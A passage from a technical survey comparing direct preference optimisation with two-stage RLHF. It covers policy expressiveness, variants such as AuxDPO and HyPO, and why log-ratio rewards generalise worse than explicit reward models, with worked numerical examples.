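where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when one log-probability rises by as much as the other falls. Asadi and colleagues also describe a wider family of constraints, which includes keeping the sum of the two probabilities fixed. They prove that, at the minimum of the loss, each of these constraints makes the preferred response more likely than before and the rejected one less likely. Across two datasets and three models with up to 13 billion parameters, C2-DPO did better than DPO on MT-Bench.

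Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty computed on responses from the current policy. This requires generating new responses during training, but nobody has to judge them. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarise Reddit posts, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and DPO won 44.4%. The KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while the score with HyPO was 8.09. HyPO still had a lower win rate on summaries than reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model.

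The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows the assumptions behind these rules. Beta is 1, and the data contain only comparisons between A and C, of which A wins 73%. Every policy listed below the reference policy in the table has the same DPO loss.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Best policy if B's reward is 2 | 0.360 | 0.587 | 0.053 |
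| Best policy if B's reward is −2 | 0.850 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| C2-DPO, logarithmic constraint | 0.824 | 0.054 | 0.121 |
| Combined probability of A and C kept fixed | 0.610 | 0.300 | 0.090 |
| Smallest KL divergence from the reference policy | 0.597 | 0.315 | 0.088 |

The last row is the limit of HyPO as its extra penalty becomes very weak. A stronger penalty would also shrink the gap between A and C.

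The logarithmic constraint produces a policy close to the best one if B is a bad response, but far from it if B is the best response. The other two rules leave B near its reference probability, which is a cautious choice when nothing is known about B. Most unseen responses to a real prompt are probably worse than those in the data, which may be why the constraints help in experiments. But that is an assumption about language that the comparisons neither support nor contradict.

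More comparisons would provide the missing information. If people also compared B with A and preferred B 73% of the time, (0.360, 0.587, 0.053) would be the only policy with the lowest loss. One way to find useful comparisons is to collect judgements on the current policy's responses, so that a response enters the data once the policy starts to produce it. Calandriello and colleagues prove that under the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF solution is a stationary point of this online version of DPO, meaning that the average training update there is zero.

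Comparisons can link two groups of responses only weakly. If a chain of ten comparisons connects two responses, and each estimated reward difference has an independent error of 0.1, the error in the total difference is about 0.32. Pukdee and colleagues measure the strength of these links with a connectivity score, which is zero when the data leave some group of responses unconnected. Their bound on the error in reward differences is inversely proportional to this score.

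They tested the idea by training explicit reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and evaluating them on UltraFeedback prompts. Two safety datasets had low connectivity to the test data, and the models trained on them were about 74% and 75% accurate. SHP, another preference dataset, had the highest connectivity, and its model was 78% accurate. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82% accuracy despite lower connectivity than SHP, partly because the rewards were further apart and so easier to rank. Four datasets are too few to separate these influences, especially since UltraFeedback also matched the test data. Still, the results suggest that the choice of responses to compare matters, as well as the number of comparisons.

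## When the language model cannot express every policy

DPO can learn the wrong reward even if people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and compare every pair of responses. If the language model cannot express the policy whose log-ratio reward matches the true reward, DPO fits a different policy, which can be worse than the model it started from.

### The surface of expressible rewards

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a reward function can assign any value to each. A model with 8 billion parameters has only 8 billion numbers to adjust. Gopalan and colleagues describe this geometrically. The space of all rewards has one dimension for each pair of prompt and response, and the log-ratio rewards of a model with d parameters form a surface in it with at most d dimensions. This surface can contain infinitely many rewards and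 still miss nearly all of the space, as a line misses nearly all of a sheet of paper.

Their main example has three responses and a single parameter, θ. The policy is

π = (exp(θ), exp(−θ), 1) / [exp(θ) + exp(−θ) + 1].

The reference policy has θ = 0 and gives each response a probability of one third. The log-ratio rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, plus the same offset for each, so the reward for response 3 is always halfway between the other two. Suppose the true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The middle reward now belongs to response 1, so no value of θ represents these rewards, whatever offset we add.

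The number of parameters alone doesn't determine whether a model can express a particular reward. A one-parameter model can represent rewards of 1, −1 and 0 exactly, while a very large model may still be unable to represent a more complicated reward. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant. It proves that such a model can express the best policy if its features can reproduce every reward in the class that contains the true one, and if the reference policy is also log-linear in those features.

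### The nearest reward, weighted by the data

When the true reward is off the surface, DPO picks the point on the surface that best predicts people's choices. Proposition 1 of Gopalan and colleagues states that, with unlimited data, the log-ratio reward DPO learns minimises

Σ n(x, y, y′) KL(true preference ‖ predicted preference),

where n(x, y, y′) is the number of comparisons between y and y′, and each KL divergence is between two probabilities of choosing y over y′. Pukdee and colleagues found the same rule for preferences that match no reward. Here a reward does match the preferences, but no available policy expresses it.

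In the example, write t for βθ. Each pair of responses calls for a different value of t:

| Pair | True reward gap | Gap the policy can express | Value of t that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 over response 3 | 1 | t | 1 |
| Response 2 over response 1 | 1 | −2t | −0.5 |
| Response 2 over response 3 | 2 | −t | −2 |

A negative t fits two of the pairs better and would favour response 2, the best one. But if people compare responses 1 and 3 more than about 3.65 times as often as each of the other pairs, the best compromise is a positive t. When Gopalan and colleagues used 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 but only 5 of each other pair, DPO arrived at θ = 0.40, which the formula also gives when beta is 1. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO arrived at θ = −0.43.

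The next table uses the equivalent rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and sets beta to 1. The last column shows the average reward minus the KL penalty.

| Policy | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average reward | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly comparing 1 with 3 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
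| Best policy of this form | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

With the lopsided data, DPO makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward. This is worse than likelihood displacement, because even the gap between responses 2 and 1 moves in the wrong direction. Every positive θ lowers the average reward. At θ = 0.1, about where IPO ended up on the same data, it is 0.968.

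More data in the same proportions would not help, and neither would a better optimiser. Poor coverage is not the cause either, since the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third. The failure in this example depends on some pairs being compared more often than others. If both responses in each comparison were drawn independently from the reference policy, all three pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve the policy.

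### Why an accurate reward model avoids the error

In two-stage training, the reward model doesn't have to be a policy. If it can give each response its own score, it learns the gaps between the rewards 1, 2 and 0 exactly, however often people compare each pair. The second stage then picks the θ with the highest penalised score. The reference policy is one of the candidates and scores 1, so the chosen policy scores at least 1. Its average reward is also at least 1, because the KL penalty is never negative. This argument works for any set of policies that includes the reference policy, but it fails if the reward model is wrong. A reward model that could only output scores of t, −t and 0 would learn t = 0.40 from the lopsided data, and the second stage would then produce the same bad policy as DPO.

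Gopalan and colleagues also work out approximately where the second stage ends up when beta is large, so that the policy stays near its starting point θ₀:

θ* ≈ θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹g.

g is the rate at which the average reward rises as the parameters change, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the KL divergence grows. (If F has no inverse, the formula uses a generalised inverse.) In the example, g is one third of the difference in reward, response 1 minus response 2, and F is 2/3. The formula gives θ* ≈ −1/(2β). The reward of response 3 does not affect this approximation because a small change in θ moves probability between the other two responses and leaves the probability of response 3 almost unchanged.

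Restricting the policy therefore enlarges the equivalence classes. When the policy is unrestricted, only a prompt-level offset leaves the best policy unchanged, but with this one-parameter policy and a large beta, any change to the reward of response 3 also leaves it unchanged. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in the linear approximation, each of these larger classes still contains exactly one log-ratio reward, so a version of Theorem 1 holds near the starting point. That reward has the smallest average square in its class under the reference policy.

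Two reward functions can lead to the same policy but predict different preferences. Rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for responses 1, 2 and 3 belong to the same enlarged class as rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express when θ = −0.5 and beta is 1. But the first set predicts that people choose response 1 over response 3 73% of the time, while the second predicts 38%. Because DPO fits the preferences, it does not select the second set, even though that set would have led to the right policy.

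### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, that lets the reward differ from the log-ratio during training. It adds an auxiliary number δ(x, y) to the log-ratio reward of each response and fits δ together with the policy. If δ were unconstrained, it could fit all the preferences by itself and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only values of δ that leave the best policy unchanged in the linear approximation. In the example, δ must be equal for responses 1 and 2 but can take any value for response 3.

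The true rewards now split into two parts:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The policy supplies the first part and δ the second. Together they fit every pair exactly, so how often each pair appears no longer matters. Gopalan and colleagues obtained θ = −0.50 whether the data were lopsided or balanced. The average reward rose to 1.20.

That is an improvement, but the best policy of this form has θ = −1.00 and an average reward of 1.42. The difference arises because the linear approximation is poor when beta is 1. When beta is 10, the approximation gives θ = −0.050, and the exact value is −0.053. When beta is 0.1, it gives θ = −5, and the exact value is about −20, although with either value the policy would produce response 2 more than 99% of the time.

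The large-beta assumption weakens the proposed fix more than the explanation of how DPO fails. Proposition 1 is exact, and so is the DPO side of the example, because the reward gaps in this family are exact multiples of βθ. With the lopsided data, t is 0.40 for any beta. At a beta of 0.1, θ is 4.0, and the policy produces response 1 in 98% of cases and the best response in only 0.03%.

For a real language model, AuxDPO keeps one auxiliary number for each response in the dataset. It enforces the restriction approximately, with a penalty on

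‖average of δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y | x)‖²,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. For large models, it computes this average separately for each batch of training data.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten possible answers each. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. Before this training, the model answered 25.4% correctly.

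| Training data | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1 | 31.7 | 39.3 |
| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 46.6 | 47.2 | 52.0 |

Other experiments measured how often three models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, gave the better of two responses the higher score. AuxDPO did better than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. However, it used more memory. In the runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the processors reserved about 81 gigabytes for AuxDPO and 26 for DPO.

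### When each model is too small

An explicit reward model can also be unable to represent every reward function. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore compare DPO and RLHF according to which of the models, reward or policy, is expressive enough. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge each method by the average true reward of its policy minus the KL penalty.

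| Reward model can express the true reward | Language model can express the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training finds the best available policy; DPO may do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; two-stage training may do worse |
| No | No | Equal if both models express the same rewards, up to an offset; otherwise either may win |

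DPO's policy is the best one for its own log-ratio reward, and the second stage of RLHF finds the best available policy for the explicit reward. Every comparison in the table therefore depends only on which reward is better.

For the case where only the language model is too small, Shi and colleagues give an example that doesn't need lopsided data. The simplest version uses the same one-parameter policy, but with rewards of, say, 1, 1 and 0 for responses 1, 2 and 3. Comparisons of response 1 with response 3 push θ up as hard as comparisons of response 2 with response 3 push it down, so with equal numbers of each pair, DPO never moves from the reference policy, which gives the bad response a third of the time. Two-stage training can do better by giving up one of the good responses. At a beta of 0.1, its best policies have θ near 10 or −10 and almost always give a single good response. They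 score 0.89 after the penalty, compared with 0.67 for the reference policy.

In this example, there is a gap only when beta is below one third. At or above that value, the KL penalty outweighs the gain from avoiding response 3, so the reference policy is the best one available and DPO correctly stays there. The large-beta analysis of Gopalan and colleagues would therefore not cover this failure. The two examples show that a restricted policy can cause problems both near the reference policy and far from it.

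Shi and colleagues show that online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, can beat both ordinary DPO and two-stage training when the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way. Proposition 1 suggests that this happens because sampling from the current policy gives more weight to pairs of responses the policy produces, so the errors move to pairs it rarely produces, where they matter less. But they also give an example where the reward model is adequate, only the policy is restricted, and online DPO still falls short.

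### Simple rewards and complicated policies

It is hard to tell from the sizes of the models which row of the table describes practice. OpenAI's InstructGPT work used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter language model, and Shi and colleagues note that developers rarely use a reward model larger than the policy. But they argue that the policy is more likely to be the inadequate one, partly because a good response can be easier to recognise than to produce.

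A more precise argument uses the token-level formula, in which the log-ratio reward of a token includes the change in soft value. That change depends on everything the reference policy might generate next, so a reward that is simple to state can require a complicated policy.

They construct a task with two tokens to show the cost. Each first token has d features, but only k of them affect its reward. An explicit reward model can exploit this sparsity by looking for a solution with few non-zero weights. DPO's log-ratio for the first token must also include the soft value of what follows, which can depend on all d features. Shi and colleagues prove that, for some version of this task, the estimation error after n comparisons is

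- at most about √(k log d / n) for an explicit reward model trained with a standard sparse method;
- at least about d / n for DPO.

Both models have the same number of parameters, and each can express what it needs to. The two methods differ only in how much data they need. If d is 10,000, k is 10 and there are 10,000 comparisons, the two bounds are 0.10 and 1, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

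The advantage shown by these bounds disappears as n grows, because d/n falls faster than the square-root bound. With the same d and k, the bounds cross at about 1.1 million comparisons, after which they no longer show that the explicit model is better. Shi and colleagues also analyse an estimator that directly limits the number of non-zero weights. Its error is at most about k log d / n, which stays below d/n for any amount of data, but it can require far more computation.

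Nika and colleagues find a similar trade-off without sparsity. For reward models with d_R features and log-linear policies with d_P features, they derive errors of about √(d_R / n) for RLHF and d_P / (βn) for DPO. Both methods also incur an error from the KL penalty. DPO is therefore at a disadvantage when the policy needs many more features than the reward or when β is small.

Nika and colleagues also consider the effect of restricting RLHF's explicit reward model. If the true reward is outside the model's class, RLHF has an additional error that more data cannot remove. DPO has a different additional term, which is multiplied by beta, and they argue that developers can control it by choosing beta well. The lopsided example is a reason for caution, because lowering beta to 0.1 there leaves DPO with an average reward of 0.98, when always giving response 2 would earn 2.

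### Constraints that come from training

Even if a network can express the best policy, training may not reach it. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary constraints on training can undermine the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024), lists several such constraints, including early stopping, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and limited numerical precision. For example, stopping after one pass through the data restricts the search to policies that training can reach in that many steps.

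RLHF and DPO respond differently to a constraint on the policy because they measure error differently. By the earlier identity J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), the second stage of RLHF, given the true reward, picks the allowed policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). DPO picks the allowed policy that best predicts the recorded comparisons. The methods agree if π* is allowed, since both errors are zero there, but otherwise they generally choose different policies.

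Hu, He and Wipf checked this with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They trained one policy with DPO and another with the RLHF objective and the true reward, and added the same weight-decay penalty to both. The two policies were almost identical without the penalty and diverged considerably as it grew.

Early stopping keeps DPO close to the reference policy when each prompt has only one comparison, but it also removes the guarantee that DPO solves the RLHF problem. Kong and colleagues conclude that DPO needs a justification that holds under such constraints. As a first step, they derive the DPO loss from an estimation problem with Gaussian noise, without reference to RLHF.

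DPO and a two-stage procedure can have the same solutions even when the range of policies is restricted, as *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* proves for one setting. This is compatible with the result of Hu, He and Wipf, who prove only that the solutions can differ. The two methods also agree in Shi and colleagues' case of two models that express the same rewards.

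The losses without an implicit reward that Hu and colleagues propose are another option. They call this family explicit preference optimisation (EXPO) and don't derive it from the best policy for a reward. The 2024 paper contains an early loss of this kind:

−log σ(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)) + λ KL(π_ref ‖ π),

where the second term is averaged over prompts and λ sets its weight. When λ is close to zero, the ideal solution reproduces the spread of human preferences. When λ is large, the solution stays at the reference policy. No equivalence with RLHF is at stake, so a constraint cannot break one.

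Minimising this loss can still produce a poor policy when the set of available policies is restricted. In the one-parameter example, the reference policy is uniform, so the first term is identical to the DPO loss with beta at 1. On the lopsided data, both are minimised at θ = 0.40. The second term pulls θ towards zero but never makes it negative, so the policy still gives response 1 a higher probability than response 2. EXPO avoids a derivation that constraints would invalidate, but it can still have too few policies available to fit the preferences.

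A more recent challenge to the equivalence is less convincing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that it holds only if the best RLHF policy makes the preferred response more probable than the rejected one. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.9, the reward gap is 1 and beta is 1. The best RLHF policy then gives the preferred response a probability of only 0.23, so the condition fails. But this policy's log-ratio reward gap is still 1, which predicts the correct 73% preference, so the same policy minimizes the DPO loss. As with IPO earlier, a correct log-ratio gap doesn't guarantee that the model will usually produce the preferred response, but that isn't evidence that DPO and RLHF have different solutions.

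### How large the gap is in real models

Yang and colleagues are more persuasive on the size of the problem. Their analysis allows for a gap between the policy that the preference data imply and the closest one the model can express, but they expect this gap to be small for networks with many more parameters than they need. This is plausible for the comparisons in the training data. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 pairs, or 680,000 responses, and the largest model that Gopalan and colleagues trained has 8 billion parameters, so it can probably adjust the log-ratio of every response in the dataset almost independently. If so, the weighted error in Proposition 1 can be close to zero, and the model does not have to fit one pair worse to fit another better, as it does in the three-response example.

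This also makes the AuxDPO results harder to interpret. The auxiliary numbers must satisfy a condition on the gradients of the responses in the data. If those gradients are linearly independent, as one would expect with far more parameters than responses, the only exact solution is to set every auxiliary number to zero, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. The implementation avoids this by enforcing the condition loosely and keeping the auxiliary numbers away from zero. Its gains are real, but they may come partly from another effect of these numbers, such as preventing the policy from fitting the training data too closely. The largest gain on MMLU-Pro, 12 percentage points, came after training on a different dataset, which suggests that the model's behavior on unfamiliar questions mattered more than its ability to fit the comparisons.

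Experiments that deliberately weaken a model are better evidence that expressiveness matters. In some experiments, Gopalan and colleagues trained only part of each network, sometimes just the last block of layers or a small set of added weights. AuxDPO had a significant advantage over DPO in the most restricted runs, as the theory predicts. But it also did better when they trained all the parameters, where the theory gives less reason to expect a difference.

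Shi and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the learned reward model by training only its last block and output layer. When they weakened only one of the two, the comparison between RLHF and online DPO came out as their theory predicts. But when they weakened neither, reinforcement learning with the true reward did better than online DPO, and its lead grew as they scaled up the rewards. A performance gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the policy class is too small, because the two methods can also differ in how well they optimise.

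None of these experiments measures how far human rewards are from the rewards a large language model can express. Measuring that would require knowing the rewards for responses that nobody has compared. To test how the amount of data affects the two kinds of reward, Shi and colleagues trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model from the same GPT-2 Large starting point, on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. Both models fitted at least 85% of their training pairs, but when data were scarce, the explicit model was more accurate at judging both which response was better and which was safer.

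## How well log-ratio rewards rank responses they were not trained on

Shi and colleagues trained two reward models from GPT-2 Large. Both fitted most of their training comparisons, but they differed in accuracy on new ones. We can't tell which reward training will find just from knowing which rewards the log-ratio can represent. An explicit reward model and a log-ratio reward can rank new responses differently even when they start from the same language model and are trained on the same comparisons with the same loss.

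### Tests on new prompts and new responses

The early evidence comes from *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024). They trained both kinds of reward on three language models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model learned from one of three datasets: UltraFeedback, Anthropic's dialogue data, or conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users judge pairs of models. They then measured how often each reward ranked the preferred response higher, both on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets.

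On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the log-ratio reward ranked 76.7% of pairs correctly and the explicit model 76.6%, averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set. On the other datasets, the averages were 63.5% and 66.3%, and the explicit model was ahead in all nine combinations, by between 1 and 5 percentage points. With Gemma-7B trained on Anthropic's data, the log-ratio reward was almost 4 points better on held-out pairs from that data but still 2 points worse on the other datasets.

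Those other datasets differ from the training data in several ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also ran tests that changed one thing at a time. In one, a Gemma-2B model trained on summaries of Reddit posts ranked summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but a different language model wrote the responses. The explicit model did better in both tests.

Even a gap of 3 points can affect later training. In iterative DPO, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on that pair. A DPO-trained Gemma-2B started with a win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Two rounds of iterative DPO raised its win rate to 13.9% with an explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the log-ratio reward.

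However, the log-ratio reward of a Gemma-2B model trained on Chatbot Arena was about 1 point better than the explicit model on two of the five other datasets. It also scored 60.1% on RewardBench, compared with 56.3% for the explicit model. With either of the other two training datasets, it scored 6 to 7 points lower than the explicit model on RewardBench.

### Checking an answer and writing one

One explanation is that a log-ratio reward has a harder job. An explicit reward model only has to score finished responses, while a log-ratio reward comes from a policy, which must also supply a probability for every next token. For a reward paid at the end of a response, the soft Bellman equation gives the best policy's probability of writing token a after text s as proportional to

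π_ref(a | s) × average of exp(R(y) / β),

where the average runs over all the ways the reference policy might finish the response after a. A reward that is cheap to compute for one response can be very expensive to average over all of them.

Suppose the prompt is a logical formula with 50 variables, and a response sets each variable to true or false. The reward is 5 if the response makes the formula true and 0 otherwise, which is quick to check. If the reference policy chooses at random and beta is 0.1, the best policy makes each correct response exp(50) times as likely as each incorrect one. Because exp(50) is several million times larger than the number of possible responses, 2⁵⁰, the policy would almost always write a correct response even if only one existed. A fast way to compute its next-token probabilities would therefore be a fast way to solve such formulas. The same argument works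 with more variables if the reward grows in proportion to their number. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast method solves every formula.

Some rewards have a short description and are fast to compute, but the next-token probabilities of the corresponding policies are NP-hard even to approximate. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, a model that generates from such a policy needs an impractical amount of either time or memory. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes this general result, and *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) credits it to a 2021 paper by a different Lin and co-authors. The result does not affect the theorem of Rafailov and colleagues, which covers all policies, including those that no practical network could compute.

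Scoring a given response with an existing policy takes little compute, because it only requires adding up the log-ratios of the tokens. But *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that finding a model's most probable complete text can be hard even when each next-token probability is easy to compute.

### Learning the simpler object

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use this difference to explain why two-stage training often beats DPO, even though in theory the extra stage should not help. A reward model trained on a set of comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and when both methods search the same set of rewards, they have the same ideal solution.

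The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same comparisons, starting point and optimiser throughout. For the two-stage version, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the current policy, used an explicit reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on those pairs. The two-stage version beat ordinary DPO after the same number of training steps. It also improved a model that had already been trained with DPO, without any new human judgements.

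Swamy and colleagues hypothesize that the reward for summaries is simpler than the best policy, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the networks are large enough to learn complicated ones. Two-stage training first finds a simple reward and then looks for its best policy, whereas DPO searches among all policies, including those that are optimal only for complicated rewards. They compare this to learning a maze. A few successful routes are enough to learn that people prefer routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but learning a policy requires learning which way to turn at every junction.

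Every policy corresponds to a log-ratio reward, but one may be harder to learn than the other. Finding the best policy for a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, whereas a policy's log-ratio reward can be computed by taking a logarithm. DPO adjusts the policy's next-token scores, so it has to learn the solution to that problem directly from comparisons.

Several of their results fit the hypothesis. They compared an explicit reward model, the sum of the policy's log-probabilities, and DPO's log-ratio. The explicit model was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, followed by the sum and then the log-ratio. The quality of the summaries selected from a large set of candidates followed the same ranking. An explicit model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging these summaries doesn't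 require a complicated function.

They also predicted that the advantage of two-stage training would disappear if generating were no harder than judging. With ordinary summaries and human preferences, the extra stage had raised the win rate by 10 to 12 percentage points across datasets of different sizes. In one test of the prediction, the task was to write two-word summaries, and the extra stage raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, a score that measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Judging by this score requires the human-written summary, and a model that has that summary can output it. The extra stage gave no improvement in this test.

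The hypothesis predicts no gap with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine the policy everywhere. It concerns how many comparisons each method needs, so it does not conflict with the theorem about what log-ratios can represent.

### Ranking without generating

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, accept that this might explain why policies trained with DPO perform worse. They deny that it explains why log-ratio rewards rank responses less accurately, because a model's log-ratio reward can distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones even if the model can't generate the correct ones.

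Their Theorem 1 shows that, when each response is either correct or incorrect, a log-ratio reward can score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ, while the chance of generating a correct response rises by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). The proof constructs a policy with this property by multiplying the reference probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β), leaving the others unchanged, and dividing everything by the normaliser Z. The log-ratio reward is then δ − β log Z for correct responses and −β log Z for incorrect ones. Since Z is at least 1, dividing by it cannot raise the increase above a factor of exp(δ/β).

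For example, suppose the reference policy writes a correct response once in a billion attempts, beta is 0.1 and the margin is 1. The factor is about 22,000, so the new policy ranks every pair correctly but still writes a correct response only about once in 45,000 attempts.

The result depends heavily on the size of the margin relative to beta. A reward that separates all correct responses from all incorrect ones by δ must also multiply the odds of generating a correct response by at least exp(δ/β). This is because at least one incorrect response must have a ratio π/π_ref no lower than the ratio for incorrect responses as a group, and every correct response must have a ratio at least exp(δ/β) times that one's. With beta at 0.01, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments, a margin of 1 would multiply the odds by about 10⁴³. The policy that was correct once in a billion attempts would become correct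 almost every time. Its success rate would stay below one half only if the margin were less than about 0.21, which would predict that people prefer a correct response to an incorrect one only 55% of the time. That margin is enough for perfect accuracy, which depends only on the order of the rewards, but it is a poor fit to people who nearly always prefer the correct response.

This limit does not apply to a reward that only has to rank certain kinds of incorrect responses, because the policy can move probability to other kinds. Their experiment on Hamiltonian cycles was such a case. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but finding one is NP-hard in general. The researchers created 1,000 training networks and 200 test networks, each with ten points. Each network had two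 responses, one listing the points in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle and one in an order that did not.

| | Explicit reward model | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training networks | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test networks | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | Cannot generate | 0 |

Both rewards came from Pythia-1B, and the figures are averages over three runs. The two were about equally accurate, differing by fewer than three test networks per run. More importantly, the policy behind the log-ratio reward never produced a correct cycle. The researchers sampled one response for each network, or 3,600 over the three runs, so the true success rate could be as high as roughly 1 in 1,200. A random ordering of ten points follows a particular cycle only about once in 181,000 attempts, so the policy could have become much better than chance without producing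 a correct cycle in this test. Still, its log-ratios ranked almost every pair correctly even though it was clearly not a good generator.

### What the policy costs to compute

Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues shows that a suitable policy exists, but it leaves open whether a practical network could compute it. The policy in the proof writes token a after text s with a probability proportional to

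π_ref(a | s) × [1 + (exp(δ/β) − 1) × share of correct continuations],

where the share is the probability that the reference policy would go on to finish correctly. For Hamiltonian cycles, computing this exactly means working out how many of the possible ways to complete a partial route are correct. That is the kind of sum that made next-token probabilities expensive in the example with the logical formula.

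A policy that needs much less computation can be enough for ranking. Suppose a policy copies the reference policy until it has written a complete answer and then checks that answer. If the answer is correct, the policy stops with the same probability as the reference policy. If it is wrong, the policy multiplies the probability of stopping by exp(−δ/β). Correct answers then have a log-ratio reward of 0 and wrong ones have −δ. The only extra computation is one check per answer, and the chance of writing a correct answer doesn't change.

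This policy moves probability from wrong answers to responses that continue after a complete answer. If the reference policy stops after a complete answer 99% of the time, and δ and beta are both 1, continuing after a wrong answer becomes about 64 times as likely. Such a response can therefore get a higher log-ratio reward than a correct answer. The policy ranks properly finished answers perfectly, but it is not a verifier in the sense of Theorem 1, which requires correct responses to rank above every incorrect one. The Hamiltonian test compared only complete lists of points, so a shortcut like this would have been enough to pass it, although nobody has shown that the trained model used one.

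The computation needed to generate responses therefore remains an obstacle to finding the best policy for some rewards, but it does not by itself prevent a log-ratio reward from ranking the responses in a typical test.

### Tokens and hidden representations

Razin and colleagues propose a different explanation, that log-ratio rewards depend more on the particular words in a response and less on its meaning. They base this on an analysis of how one training step on one comparison changes the reward of another response.

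As a language model reads text, it computes a hidden representation, a list of numbers that captures much of the text's meaning. An explicit reward model multiplies this list by a list of weights, u, and adds up the results. To keep the analysis simple, the researchers assume that training changes only the last layer of each model, so the hidden representations stay fixed. A training step on prompt x then changes the explicit reward of response y′ to prompt x′ by

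ηg × ⟨h(x′, y′), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)⟩.

Here h is the hidden representation, η is the step size, g is the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice, and angle brackets denote the dot product. The reward of y′ rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the preferred response's representation than with the rejected one's. The words in y′ affect this change only through the representation.

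For a log-ratio reward, the formula instead has a term for each pairing of a token in y′ with a token in either training response. Each term still depends on the representations of the preceding text, but it also has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. For the preferred response, this coefficient is positive when the two tokens are the same, but it can be negative when they differ, especially if either token could plausibly have appeared in the other's place. Words with similar meanings often fit the same place in a sentence, so raising the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

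Suppose a question has four possible one-word responses, "yes", "no", "sure" and "never", and training compares only "yes" with "no". The table shows the effect of raising the raw score of "yes" by 1 and lowering that of "no" by 1, with beta set to 1. The last column shows an explicit reward model that represents "yes" and "sure" similarly, and "no" and "never" similarly.

| Response | Reference probability | New probability | Log-ratio reward | Explicit reward |
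|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.40 | 0.726 | 0.596 | 1.0 |
| no | 0.30 | 0.074 | −1.404 | −1.0 |
| sure | 0.20 | 0.134 | −0.404 | 0.8 |
| never | 0.10 | 0.067 | −0.404 | −0.9 |

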